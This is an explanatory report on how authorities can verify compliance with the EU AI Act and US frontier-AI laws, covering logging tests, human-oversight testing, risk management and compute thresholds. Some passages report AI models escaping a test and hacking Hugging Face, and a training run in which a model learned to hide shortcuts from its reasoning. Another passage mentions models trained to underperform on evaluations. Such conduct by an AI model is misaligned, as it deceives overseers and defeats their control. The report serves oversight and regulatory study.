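A tool that writes no logs can answer exactly like one that logs everything, so queries alone can neither confirm nor refute compliance with Article 12. A request number returned with each score doesn't prove that the tool keeps logs, because software can generate such numbers without storing anything. Slow responses don't prove it either, because a busy server can also cause them. Logging can slow a system down, according to the introduction to the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging.

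Queries are much more useful when the tester can also read the logs. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 21*, an authority can request logs from a provider, but only those the provider controls. Deployers have a general duty to cooperate with authorities. A journalist has no power to request logs and would need the help of an employer that holds them.

### The marked-query test

Suppose an authority wants to know whether the hiring tool records every score. The authority's tester writes 60 CVs, each with a marker that no real applicant would have, such as a former employer with a random twelve-letter name. The tester submits them through ordinary accounts, saves each file with its submission time and score, and tells nobody at the company. A month later the authority requests all the tool's logs for the period, without mentioning the markers, and the tester searches them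 for the 60 CVs.

If the logs omit a share f of events at random, the chance that k independent queries reveal at least one gap has the same form as the chance that repeated attacks succeed:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With f at 5% and k at 60, this is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Smaller gaps need many more queries.

| Share of events missing | 20 queries | 60 queries | 300 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% |
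| 5% | 64% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If all 60 entries appear, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on the share of similar events that would be missing. If three are missing, the best estimate of that share is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 14%.

The entries that do appear are strong evidence that the tool can log such events. The company could not have guessed the twelve-letter names, so something must have recorded those queries when they arrived. The company may still have reconstructed the entries from other records, such as its web server's traffic, but an inspector can check for this by examining the logging software.

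A missing entry is harder to interpret. The tester received a score, so the query reached the tool. But the tool may have been unable to record it (a failure under Article 12), someone may have deleted the entry too early (Article 19), or the company may have handed over an incomplete copy (Article 21). The provider could also argue that an ordinary score is not an event the Act requires it to record.

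### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that each query has the same chance of falling into a gap, independently of the others, but real gaps often cluster. If the logging software fails for one whole day in every 20, sending all 60 queries on the same day has only a 5% chance of revealing the problem. Choosing each query's time at random over several months makes the queries independent even when the gaps cluster, which brings the chance back to 95%.

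Sending test inputs at random times doesn't help when gaps in the log depend on content. Suppose the logging software crashes whenever someone uploads a corrupt file, and corrupt files make up 5% of uploads. A tester who uploads sixty well-formed CVs will never find this fault, so they need a separate batch for each kind of event.

The logging triggers in the ISO/IEC draft are a useful guide to what those batches should contain. The triggers include user requests, software errors, outlier inputs and potential attacks. A tester can try to cause these with an ordinary CV, a corrupt file, a 90-page CV and a CV with hidden instructions. The draft also lists model drift and actions by human overseers, which a tester can't cause through the API.

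Matching queries to log entries can also fail. To protect applicants' privacy, the provider may log only the time and score. If the tool handles ten CVs a second and the tester's clock could be two seconds fast or slow, about 40 entries could match each query by time. A request number returned with the score would identify the right entry, if the log includes it. The test also assumes that the company treats the tester's accounts like any others, since a company that recognised them could log their queries more carefully.

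Independent counts can catch some omissions that marked queries miss. If the provider billed its customers for 48,200 scores in May and the log contains 45,900, nearly 5% of the scores are missing from the log. Article 26 allows a similar check on biometric searches of recorded material, because the deployer must document each use in the relevant police file and show that file to the authority on request. An inspector can compare the file with the log, but would not find a search that officers kept out of both.

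### The same method in auditing

Auditors have long tested accounting software in this way. In the *test data* technique, an auditor invents transactions, works out the correct results, runs the transactions through the client's program and compares its output with those results. A payroll test might include a claim for 200 hours of work in one week, which the program should reject. However, the auditor may be testing a copy of the program that differs from the one in daily use.

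An *integrated test facility* avoids this by adding a fictitious department or customer to the live records. The auditor's test transactions go through ordinary processing alongside real ones, and the auditor follows them into the ledger. Someone has to remove the test transactions afterwards so they don't distort the accounts.

Marked queries work like an integrated test facility, except that the tester checks the log instead of the ledger, and they need similar care. An invented applicant could take an interview place from a real one, and a tool that retrains on live data could learn from the invented CVs. A cooperating employer can protect real applicants by setting up a fictitious vacancy, but it would then know about the test and might warn the provider.

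Auditors also work in the opposite direction, picking entries from the ledger and looking for the invoice behind each one. This catches invented transactions, which auditors would miss if they only traced known transactions into the ledger. An inspector who suspects that a company has padded its logs could likewise pick log entries at random and look for the application behind each one.

### Retention and events the log leaves out

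To test whether a company keeps log entries for six months, a tester could send queries in mid-January, and the authority could request the logs in February and again in early July. If an entry is there in February but not in July, the company has probably deleted it too soon. Because this test must run for nearly six months, an inspector can only read the deletion settings and the retention policy for a tool that came on the market last month.

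Six months is also only a minimum. If national law gave rejected applicants a year to bring a discrimination claim, six months might not be an "appropriate" period for a hiring tool. Data protection law could instead require earlier deletion.

A log can record everything it was designed to record and still omit the event needed to explain a decision. Suppose an employer raises its cut-off score from 60 to 65, and its software then rejects an applicant who scored 62. If the log records scores but not changes to the cut-off, a reviewer can't use it to explain the rejection. Similarly, the minimum fields for biometric systems cover input data that led to a match, so if the system fails to recognise a wanted person, the log may not include the image it missed.

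According to the introduction to the ISO/IEC draft, developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), a draft European standard on logging, therefore includes a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. An inspector can test a log by taking ten past complaints and trying to work out from it what happened in each. For some complaints, the inspector will also need to know whether a recruiter really reviewed the score, which is a question about human oversight.

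### Hash chains and external timestamps

A company that expects an inspection could edit its logs, and marked queries would not reveal this if the company happened to leave the tester's entries alone. A *hash chain* can make such edits visible. A hash function turns any data into a short string, and with a secure one it is infeasible to find two different inputs that give the same string. The logging software hashes each entry eᵢ together with the hash before it:

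hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

If someone changes a score in entry 500 of 10,000, the hash of that entry changes, and so does every later hash. An inspector who already has the original final hash can recompute the chain and see that the final hash no longer matches. But if only the company holds the hashes, it can change the score, recompute the last 9,501 hashes almost instantly and present a chain with no visible fault.

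An external timestamp prevents this. For example, the software can send its latest hash every hour to an independent service, which adds the time and signs the result. The service doesn't need to see any applicant's data. If the company later changes an entry covered by a signed hash, the chain will no longer match that hash.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain held only by the company | The entries are consistent with the hashes | Whether the company rewrote both |
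| Hash chain with external timestamps | The entries existed in their present form by the signed time | Whether they are true, and whether any events are missing |
| Marked queries found in the log | Something recorded those queries | Whether the log omits or misstates other events |

A timestamp shows only the latest time at which the company could have written an entry. With hourly timestamps, the company could falsify a score before the next signature. It could also keep two chains, one accurate and one flattering, get timestamps for both and show the inspector only the flattering one. If the company had to deposit each hash with the authority as soon as it created it, it would have to choose one chain before it knew what the inspector would ask about.

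Hash chains also complicate deletion, since erasing an applicant's data from an entry would break the chain. The software can instead combine each entry's contents with a random value and chain only the hash of the result. The company can then delete the contents and the random value but keep the hash.

Article 12 mentions none of these techniques. A provider could argue that a plain text file its administrators can edit satisfies the wording, although the file would be much weaker evidence in a dispute.

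### Status of the logging standards

ISO/IEC 24970 is meant to supply the technical detail, and prEN 18229-1 is meant to connect it to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that prEN 18229-1 will contain the mapping to legal requirements that supports a presumption of conformity. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the ISO/IEC draft by the German engineering association VDE, lists error codes, severity levels, recovery steps and timestamps among the information to log. The draft does not impose a fixed format, so two providers could both follow it and produce quite different logs, and an authority would need each provider's documentation to search them.

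Neither standard is finished. Voting on the ISO/IEC draft closed in February 2026, and Smith reported in June that the text had reached its final draft stage. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it as a final draft in December, and DIN still listed the European adoption as a project in November.

The European draft is further behind. CEN-CENELEC sent it to DIN and its other national members for comment in May 2026, more than 15 months after the original due date. A standards catalogue lists its publication date as 30 May 2027. If it is published then, providers of hiring tools will have about six months to apply it before the duty begins in December 2027. The presumption of conformity would start even later, since the quality management standard took about three months after its adoption to gain legal effect.

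## Human oversight

A log entry can record that a recruiter clicked "approve" next to a score of 62, but not whether the recruiter understood the score or felt free to reject it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems that people can "effectively" oversee, and Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign suitable people to oversee them.

### The abilities an overseer must have

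The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the system to be supplied to the deployer in a way that gives its overseers five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Ability under Article 14(4) | What queries can show | What else an inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Whether it reports uncertainty or warns about unsuitable inputs | The instructions, the monitoring screen and training records |
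| (b) Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Almost nothing | On-screen warnings, training materials and a test with inserted errors |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Whether any explanations are readable | Overseers' own interpretations of sample outputs |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | Nothing, if the endpoint only returns scores | A trial from the overseer's screen, override records and interviews |
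| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Whether it halts, if the endpoint accepts a stop command | A trial on a test copy, including what happens to unfinished work |

A tester can send a hiring tool a blurred CV and see whether it returns a low-confidence warning with the score. But the employer's software may drop the warning before the score reaches the recruiter, so an inspector also has to look at the recruiter's screen.

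A stop command is easier to test on a system that acts by itself. Suppose the employer also uses an AI agent to book interviews. A tester can ask it to invite ten colleagues, tell it to stop after the third invitation and check whether any more arrive. If none do, the command worked that time. The inspector still needs to know whether recruiters can give the same command, and whether stopping the agent can leave an applicant with an invitation to an interview that isn't in anyone's calendar.

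The inspector also needs to test any override button, because it might only add a comment to the file while the software sends the original decision anyway. To do this, the inspector can reject a recommendation and follow that application to the end.

A system that has no button for human intervention may still comply, because Article 14(3) lets the provider build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider's instructions could tell employers to make every final decision in their own recruitment software. The inspector would then have to examine that software.

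### Competence, training and authority

Article 26(2) requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, companies often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart may show who is responsible for oversight, but not whether that person has had any training or has time to do the work.

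Dated training records and assessment results are better evidence of competence. An inspector can measure workload by dividing working time by the number of cases. A recruiter who handles 400 recommendations in seven hours has 63 seconds for each, which may be enough to check for a forklift licence but not to reassess a candidate's career. Article 26 does not mention workload, but the "necessary support" it requires plausibly includes time.

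An operator's authority to intervene is harder to document. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2025) summarises guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions. Under this guidance, operators should be able to intervene independently and without fear of repercussions. An inspector can ask recruiters what happened the last time they overrode the tool. The inspector can also check whether their bonuses depend on how many applications they process, because a written policy that allows overrides means little if recruiters lose money by using it.

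### Two separate verifications for biometric identification

Article 14(5) has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so an inspector looking at a police system has to check first whether such an exemption applies.

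The second person named in the log may have copied the first, so two names do not prove two separate verifications. If each person alone would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches, two people working independently would both confirm about 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If the second always copies the first, the figure stays at 30%.

An inspector could therefore give both people 100 pairs of faces known to be false matches. If each person confirms 30 pairs and 28 of those are the same, their mistakes are clearly not independent. The second person may be copying the first, or some pairs may look so alike that they would fool anyone. To help distinguish these explanations, the inspector could repeat the test with new pairs of similar difficulty and hide the first person's answers from the second.

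### Human involvement on paper

A company can include a person in its procedure without giving that person any influence on the result. Data protection law already addresses this. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are "based solely" on automated processing. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines under which a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result.

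The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many employers with automated recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions, without meaningful human involvement, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

An instant rejection shows an outsider that nobody read the application first. It does not necessarily breach Article 14, though, since a recruiter might review rejections afterwards and be able to reverse them.

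Override records give more evidence of whether people catch the tool's mistakes. Suppose recruiters accepted all 5,000 of its recommendations last year, and testing shows that about 5% of them are wrong. The recruiters probably let about 250 mistakes through. This estimate depends on a complete log. A high override rate would not prove good oversight, because the recruiters might be overriding correct recommendations.

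### Experiments on overseers

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on this by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Members of the public first spent five minutes adding numbers and played a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to "hire" for the adding task or lend to. The professional's pay depended on how one of the people they chose had performed.

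One group of professionals decided alone. A second group received recommendations from a "generic" AI that considered gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. A third group used a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had.

Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time. They followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into a bias against women with the generic AI, which also made them less likely to choose Italians.

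The professionals didn't choose better performers with AI support either, as the averages show.

| Average result | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sums by the people hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Correct sums if professionals had always followed the AI | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |
| Repayment on a loan of 100 | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Repayment if professionals had always followed the AI | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |

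The AI's advantage may be overstated, because the researchers did not evaluate it on a separate set of people. The conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, attributes the results to algorithm aversion (reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice), not automation bias. Article 14 names only over-reliance, but an overseer who rejects good recommendations also causes mistakes.

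No one in the experiment had to find errors, so it can't measure what share of errors overseers catch. Professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it, which suggests that recruiters can't reliably report in interviews how much they rely on a tool. They can probably still give useful evidence about their training and workload. In 13 follow-up interviews, professionals generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own views on fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

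Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval before adopting the algorithm.

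Some evidence points the other way, and Green discusses part of it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child abuse and neglect overrode many of a tool's erroneous risk scores. Oversight may also have purposes besides catching errors. *Better Together*, an article on the AI Act, links it to accountability, empathy and non-discrimination. A rejected applicant may value a person who will listen and answer for the decision, even if that person would not have spotted the mistake unprompted.

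That is a good reason to keep a person involved, but it does not satisfy Article 14(2), which requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks. Green's evidence concerns people in general and can't show whether one employer's recruiters catch mistakes, which the employer can find out by testing them.

### Inserting known errors

The test covers the whole decision process, including the human overseer, who is absent from LARA's scenarios. Suppose recruiters receive 400 of the hiring tool's judgments on whether applicants meet a job's minimum requirements. The tester has put errors in 40, for example by marking an applicant without a forklift licence as qualified, and has checked that the other 360 are right. The recruiters work as usual, and the tester counts how many of the 40 errors they correct.

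If they correct 12, the catch rate is 30%. The 95% confidence interval contains every true rate p that is close enough to 30% for chance to explain the difference:

|0.30 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/40)

This gives a range of about 18% to 45%. Even at the top of the range, the recruiters would miss more than half of such errors. If they had caught none of the 40, the same formula would give an upper limit of about 9%.

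The tester must also count how many correct judgments the recruiters overturn. Someone who rejected 30% of all judgments at random would catch 30% of the errors without reading any CVs. If the recruiters overturn only 18 of the 360 correct judgments, or 5%, they can to some extent tell correct judgments from wrong ones.

They may still do more harm than good. In 10,000 applications, a tool that is 95% accurate makes 500 mistakes. The recruiters would correct 150 of these, but would overturn 475 of the 9,500 correct judgments, which raises the total number of mistakes from 500 to 825. If e is the tool's error rate, c the catch rate and f the share of correct judgments overturned, review reduces the number of mistakes only when:

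e × c > (1 − e) × f

If e is 5% and c is 30%, f has to be below about 1.6%. Mistakes also differ in seriousness, so a reviewer who catches the few worst ones may be worth having even if the total number of mistakes rises.

An average can hide large differences between recruiters. If four recruiters each saw ten of the errors, one might have caught nine and the others one each. The confidence interval would then be misleading, because it is calculated as if the 40 results were independent. The employer would also need to find out what the successful recruiter did differently.

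A low catch rate also does not show who is at fault. The provider's screen may hide the information recruiters need, or the employer may give them too little time. The tester can repeat the test with new errors and twice as much time per case. If the catch rate rises from 30% to 70%, workload is probably the main problem.

The Act does not set a minimum catch rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes the definition of "effective" oversight as an unsolved problem. A 30% catch rate is therefore evidence for an authority to weigh, along with the harm the missed errors would cause, and not an automatic breach.

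### Running the test without harming anyone

The safest method is to use a copy of the software and invented applicants, so that a missed error affects nobody. But recruiters will know it is a test and probably pay more attention than usual, so the result is best read as an upper estimate of their normal performance.

A test in the live queue is more realistic but needs safeguards. As with marked queries, the employer can add invented applicants, but it must remove them before anyone draws up a shortlist. Airport security software similarly adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and discloses it after the screener responds. Changing the recommendations for real applicants would be much harder to justify, because a recruiter who missed the error could reject a qualified person.

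A test can be fair even if staff don't know its date. The employer can tell them that inserted errors will appear at random during the year, and report results by team instead of by name. Employment and data protection law may also require the employer to consult staff first. The inserted errors should be rare, since recruiters who find an error in every tenth case will soon start looking for them.

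An employer can check human oversight using past cases instead of inserting test cases. If its hiring tool misread photographed CVs for a week in March, the employer can check how many of the resulting mistakes recruiters corrected at the time. A test can't have affected the recruiters' behaviour, but the employer can only count the mistakes that somebody later discovered.

The employer can order any of these tests because it directs the recruiters' work. The provider can supply the software but has no authority over the employer's staff. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option for organisations. A market surveillance authority could request a test under the deployer's duty to cooperate, but Article 26 does not mention such tests, so an employer might dispute the request. It would be simpler for the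 authority to ask for the results of tests the employer has already run.

A journalist can test oversight using errors the tool already makes, but can't insert new ones. If API queries show that the tool wrongly fails photographed CVs, the journalist can send qualified applications in that form through the careers page and count how many the employer rejects. This takes up recruiters' time, and the journalist must withdraw quickly from any interview offered.

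### What Spain's AI supervisor expects

A non-binding guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), includes a version of the inserted-error test. The provider builds a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The deployer uses it before release and in training, then analyses how staff respond. In the guide's example, a system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to notice the error, mark it and enter the right dose. AESIA would allow the mode only in test environments, because using it in production could cause a real error.

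For high-risk systems, the guide generally recommends that a person validate each action before it takes effect rather than review it afterwards, because the harm may be hard to reverse. In both cases, the system should record what it proposed and what the person did, which would give an inspector the data to calculate override rates.

The guide also lists 32 documents that could serve as evidence. Twenty come from the provider, eleven from the deployer and one from both. They include:

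- manuals for the overseer's interface
- governance models for development and for use, the latter covering staff training
- the deployer's explanation of how much autonomy the system has
- a description of how to interrupt the system
- manuals for the forced error mode

Most of these documents describe what the system should do or how people should supervise it. An employer could produce every document it is responsible for without showing that a recruiter has ever caught a mistake. The list includes manuals that describe the forced error mode, but it doesn't explicitly include the results of using that mode, which would be the most direct evidence that oversight works.

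## Risk management, quality systems and developers' safety duties

Several duties in the AI Act require ongoing work, such as looking for risks or reporting accidents. A provider can neglect most of this work without changing its system's outputs.

| Provision | What the provider must do | What queries can add | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Identify and reduce risks, and judge whether those that remain are acceptable | Examples of harms that got through | Dated risk lists, test plans and interviews |
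| Article 11, technical documentation | Complete a file before release and keep it current | Contradictions between the file and the system | The file and its version history |
| Article 17, quality management | Maintain written procedures and assign responsibilities | Very little | Records of staff following the procedures |
| Article 72, post-market monitoring | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale | Whether a reported fault persists | The monitoring plan, complaints and analyses |
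| Article 73, incident reporting | Report serious incidents to the authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them | Possible incidents | The authority's records, and emails showing when staff knew |
| Article 55, systemic risk | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Safeguards that fail | Evaluation records, incident files and security tests |

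For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider assesses its own conformity. No outside body has to read the file before release.

### Two developers with the same model

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, develop hiring tools with identical weights. Before release, Alder's staff list what could go wrong, including lower scores for people who took parental leave. They set two points as the largest acceptable gap, measure a gap of 1.4 points and record who accepted it. Birch's staff check that the tool runs and then release it.

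A tester who submits thousands of paired CVs will find a gap of about 1.4 points at both companies. Only Alder has done what Article 9 requires, but that work did not change its tool. Birch can't make up for its failure to comply by measuring the gap after a complaint, because the test had to be done before release.

For the parental-leave gap, it is reasonable to argue that if the tools are equally safe, the law should regulate the result rather than the process. A legislature could replace the process duty with a maximum gap of two points, and queries could then settle compliance. But this works only for harms that legislators can name and testers can measure. By the rule of three, showing that a failure occurs in fewer than one in a million uses would take three million tests without a failure, and if the failure could kill people, nobody should wait for it to show up in the statistics.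 Alder's list is also useful after release. If an employer starts using the tool for a new kind of job, Alder's staff can check which of their assumptions no longer hold.

### What a harmful output shows

If the tool's explanation for a low score is that a gap in the applicant's career "suggests illness", any safeguard the company had against guesses about health failed at least once. The output does not show whether the company had a risk process, because it could have occurred with or without one.

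| What happened inside the company | Could the company have complied with Article 9? |
|---|---|
| Staff foresaw the problem, added a filter and accepted the few cases it would miss | Yes, if the remaining risk was acceptable |
| Staff foresaw the problem and did nothing | Probably not |
| Staff looked for risks but missed this one | Yes, if it was not reasonably foreseeable |
| Nobody looked for risks | No |

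How often the fault occurs helps to narrow these down. If the tool guesses at illness for 40% of CVs with a career gap, a pre-release test on 200 such CVs would almost certainly have revealed it, so either nobody ran a sensible test or somebody ignored the result. If it happens once in 20,000, the same test would have missed it 99% of the time (0.99995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99), so even a careful company could have released the tool without knowing about the fault.

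### Checking incident reports against outside sources

Outsiders may know about an incident without knowing whether the provider reported it, because they can't see the authority's files. The authority can compare the incidents outsiders have found with those providers have reported. Suppose journalists and complainants have uncovered 20 serious incidents involving hiring tools, providers have reported 30, and 12 incidents are on both lists. If the lists are independent, providers report about 60% of incidents (12/20), and the true total is about 50 (30/0.6).

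With 20 outside cases, the 95% confidence interval for the reporting rate runs from about 39% to 78%. The true rate may be lower than 60% because the lists are probably not independent, as a provider is more likely to report an incident that newspapers have already covered. The eight unreported incidents are worth investigating, but each is a breach only if it was serious in the Act's sense and the provider knew about it. Staff emails and complaint records could show whether these conditions were met.

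### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places similar duties on developers of the most powerful models. *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists four duties for certain developers: publishing a safety framework, posting a report before releasing a new frontier model, sending catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and reporting critical safety incidents. Anyone can check online whether the framework and the pre-release report exist, but the risk assessments and incident reports go to the government.

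In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature acknowledges that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", as well as on transparency. The law requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Publication shows that the developer wrote one, but an inspector would need internal records to find out whether staff follow it.

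Publication gives testers something to check, because SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with the framework. If a developer reports that its filters block 99% of one kind of cyberattack request, but they block 70% of similar requests in a lawful test, the statement looks false. Testers can't check a vague promise to "take security seriously" this way, so developers have some reason to be vague.

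*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. It adds that the state still needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

An incident in 2026 exposed a gap in SB 53's reporting duty. After OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen the law, which it had opposed, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or a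 catastrophic risk that has come about. An outsider could therefore have proved that the hack happened and that nobody had reported it to the state without finding a breach of SB 53. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety practices. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois has passed a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But each developer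 largely sets the standard it will be held to, which is a drawback for verification. A developer with a modest framework may find it easier to comply than one with an ambitious framework, even if its models are riskier.

### A training error at Google

Some safety problems are visible only to the developer. Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), which Google published alongside its new model in October, describes one. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning, so the model could take a shortcut and avoid the penalty by not mentioning it.

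Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in the forum post *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of silent shortcuts rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

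Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the total grew in proportion to the signs of shortcuts in its solutions. It would have mentioned 89 of the 100 at the start and about 80 of the 126 at the end. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a 10% improvement, although the model was taking a quarter more of them.

An outsider who reads a finished model's reasoning could make this mistake. An inspector would need the training settings and results from several stages of training to learn why the model mentions few shortcuts. Judging developers by what they publish is also a problem, because a company that never looked for such errors would have none to disclose, and its safety report might look better than Google's.

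### Training compute as a legal threshold

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so falls under Article 55, if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model still poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

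Training compute is a fact about a model's history. A developer can train a small model on a larger model's answers (distillation) and get similar behavior with much less computation. Two models could in principle give identical outputs even though one took 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and the other 2 × 10²⁵, and no endpoint test could then show which of them the law presumes to pose systemic risk.

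Outsiders can try to estimate the number. For a standard language model with N parameters (adjustable weights) trained on D tokens, a common approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. Response speed and price may give a rough idea of the model's size, but they give almost no information about the number of training tokens.

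The other common method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × training time

Suppose a company trains a model for 30 days on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the training achieves 40% of the chips' peak speed (a utilisation of 40%), the total is about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations. At 35% utilisation, it is about 9.1 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. Even a leaked invoice for the chips would not show whether the training passed the threshold, but the developer's training logs could.

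Outsiders have typically overestimated Anthropic's training compute, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by the company's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic staff have clarified that this count includes training after the initial phase, according to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

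This matters in California because SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. On Kaplan's figures, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall outside that definition, and the law would not require a pre-release report for them. Anthropic would still owe the law's company-wide duties if it had trained even one model above the threshold. The figures don't show whether the models are below the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower. They also come from the company, so an authority would have to see the logs before relying on them.

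Legislators chose compute because it was measurable before release and used to track capability fairly well. When the EU drafted the AI Act, initial training accounted for 90–99% of total compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on distillation, synthetic data and later training. The Act's recitals count computation used for synthetic data and fine-tuning, which makes the legal total more complete but even harder to estimate from outside.

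*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's training-compute threshold by the end of 2028. If outsiders overestimate training compute, forecasts that rely on their estimates may be too high. A threshold based on test results would be easier to check by querying, but a developer could train a model to underperform on the tests.

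### How much a plausible document proves

If queries can't verify these duties, authorities will have to rely heavily on documents. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *AIReg-Bench*, show how easily a language model can write such documents. They wanted to test whether AI can assess compliance with the AI Act, but found almost no real technical documentation that was public. They therefore had GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive model from 2025, write 120 excerpts of documentation for invented high-risk systems.

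The model first described systems for eight uses, including hiring and credit scoring. For each system, it then received one article of the Act (9, 10, 12, 14 or 15) and planned whether and how the system would breach that article. Finally, it wrote the excerpt as if it were a provider trying to demonstrate compliance. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards breaches.

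Three people from a team of six lawyers, law graduates and law students rated each excerpt from 1 to 5. The median rating was 4 for plausibility, meaning whether a large European company might realistically hand such a document to its assessor. For compliance, 111 of the 360 ratings were 5. The systems described did not exist, so nobody had carried out any of the risk assessments or tests in the excerpts. The study therefore shows that good writing and appropriate detail are weak evidence that a provider did the work. It does not show that the raters would have mistaken a forged file for a real one, because they were judging the systems as described and had no real files for comparison.

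The raters also disagreed with each other, so a provider's result could depend on who reads its file. Their agreement was 0.651, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Marino and colleagues consider this too low for strong conclusions. In the worst case, three people read the same excerpt on risk management for a credit-scoring system and rated its compliance 1, 5 and 5. Much of the disagreement came from two raters, one unusually strict and one unusually lenient. Excluding them would have raised agreement to 0.786.

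Language models can assess such files about as well as they can write them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance scores were within one point of the median human score for all but seven excerpts. o3 mini's scores tended to be too high, exceeding the human median in 54% of cases and falling below it in only 2%. But even a perfect assessment would show only whether the system described in a file complies, not whether the description is true.

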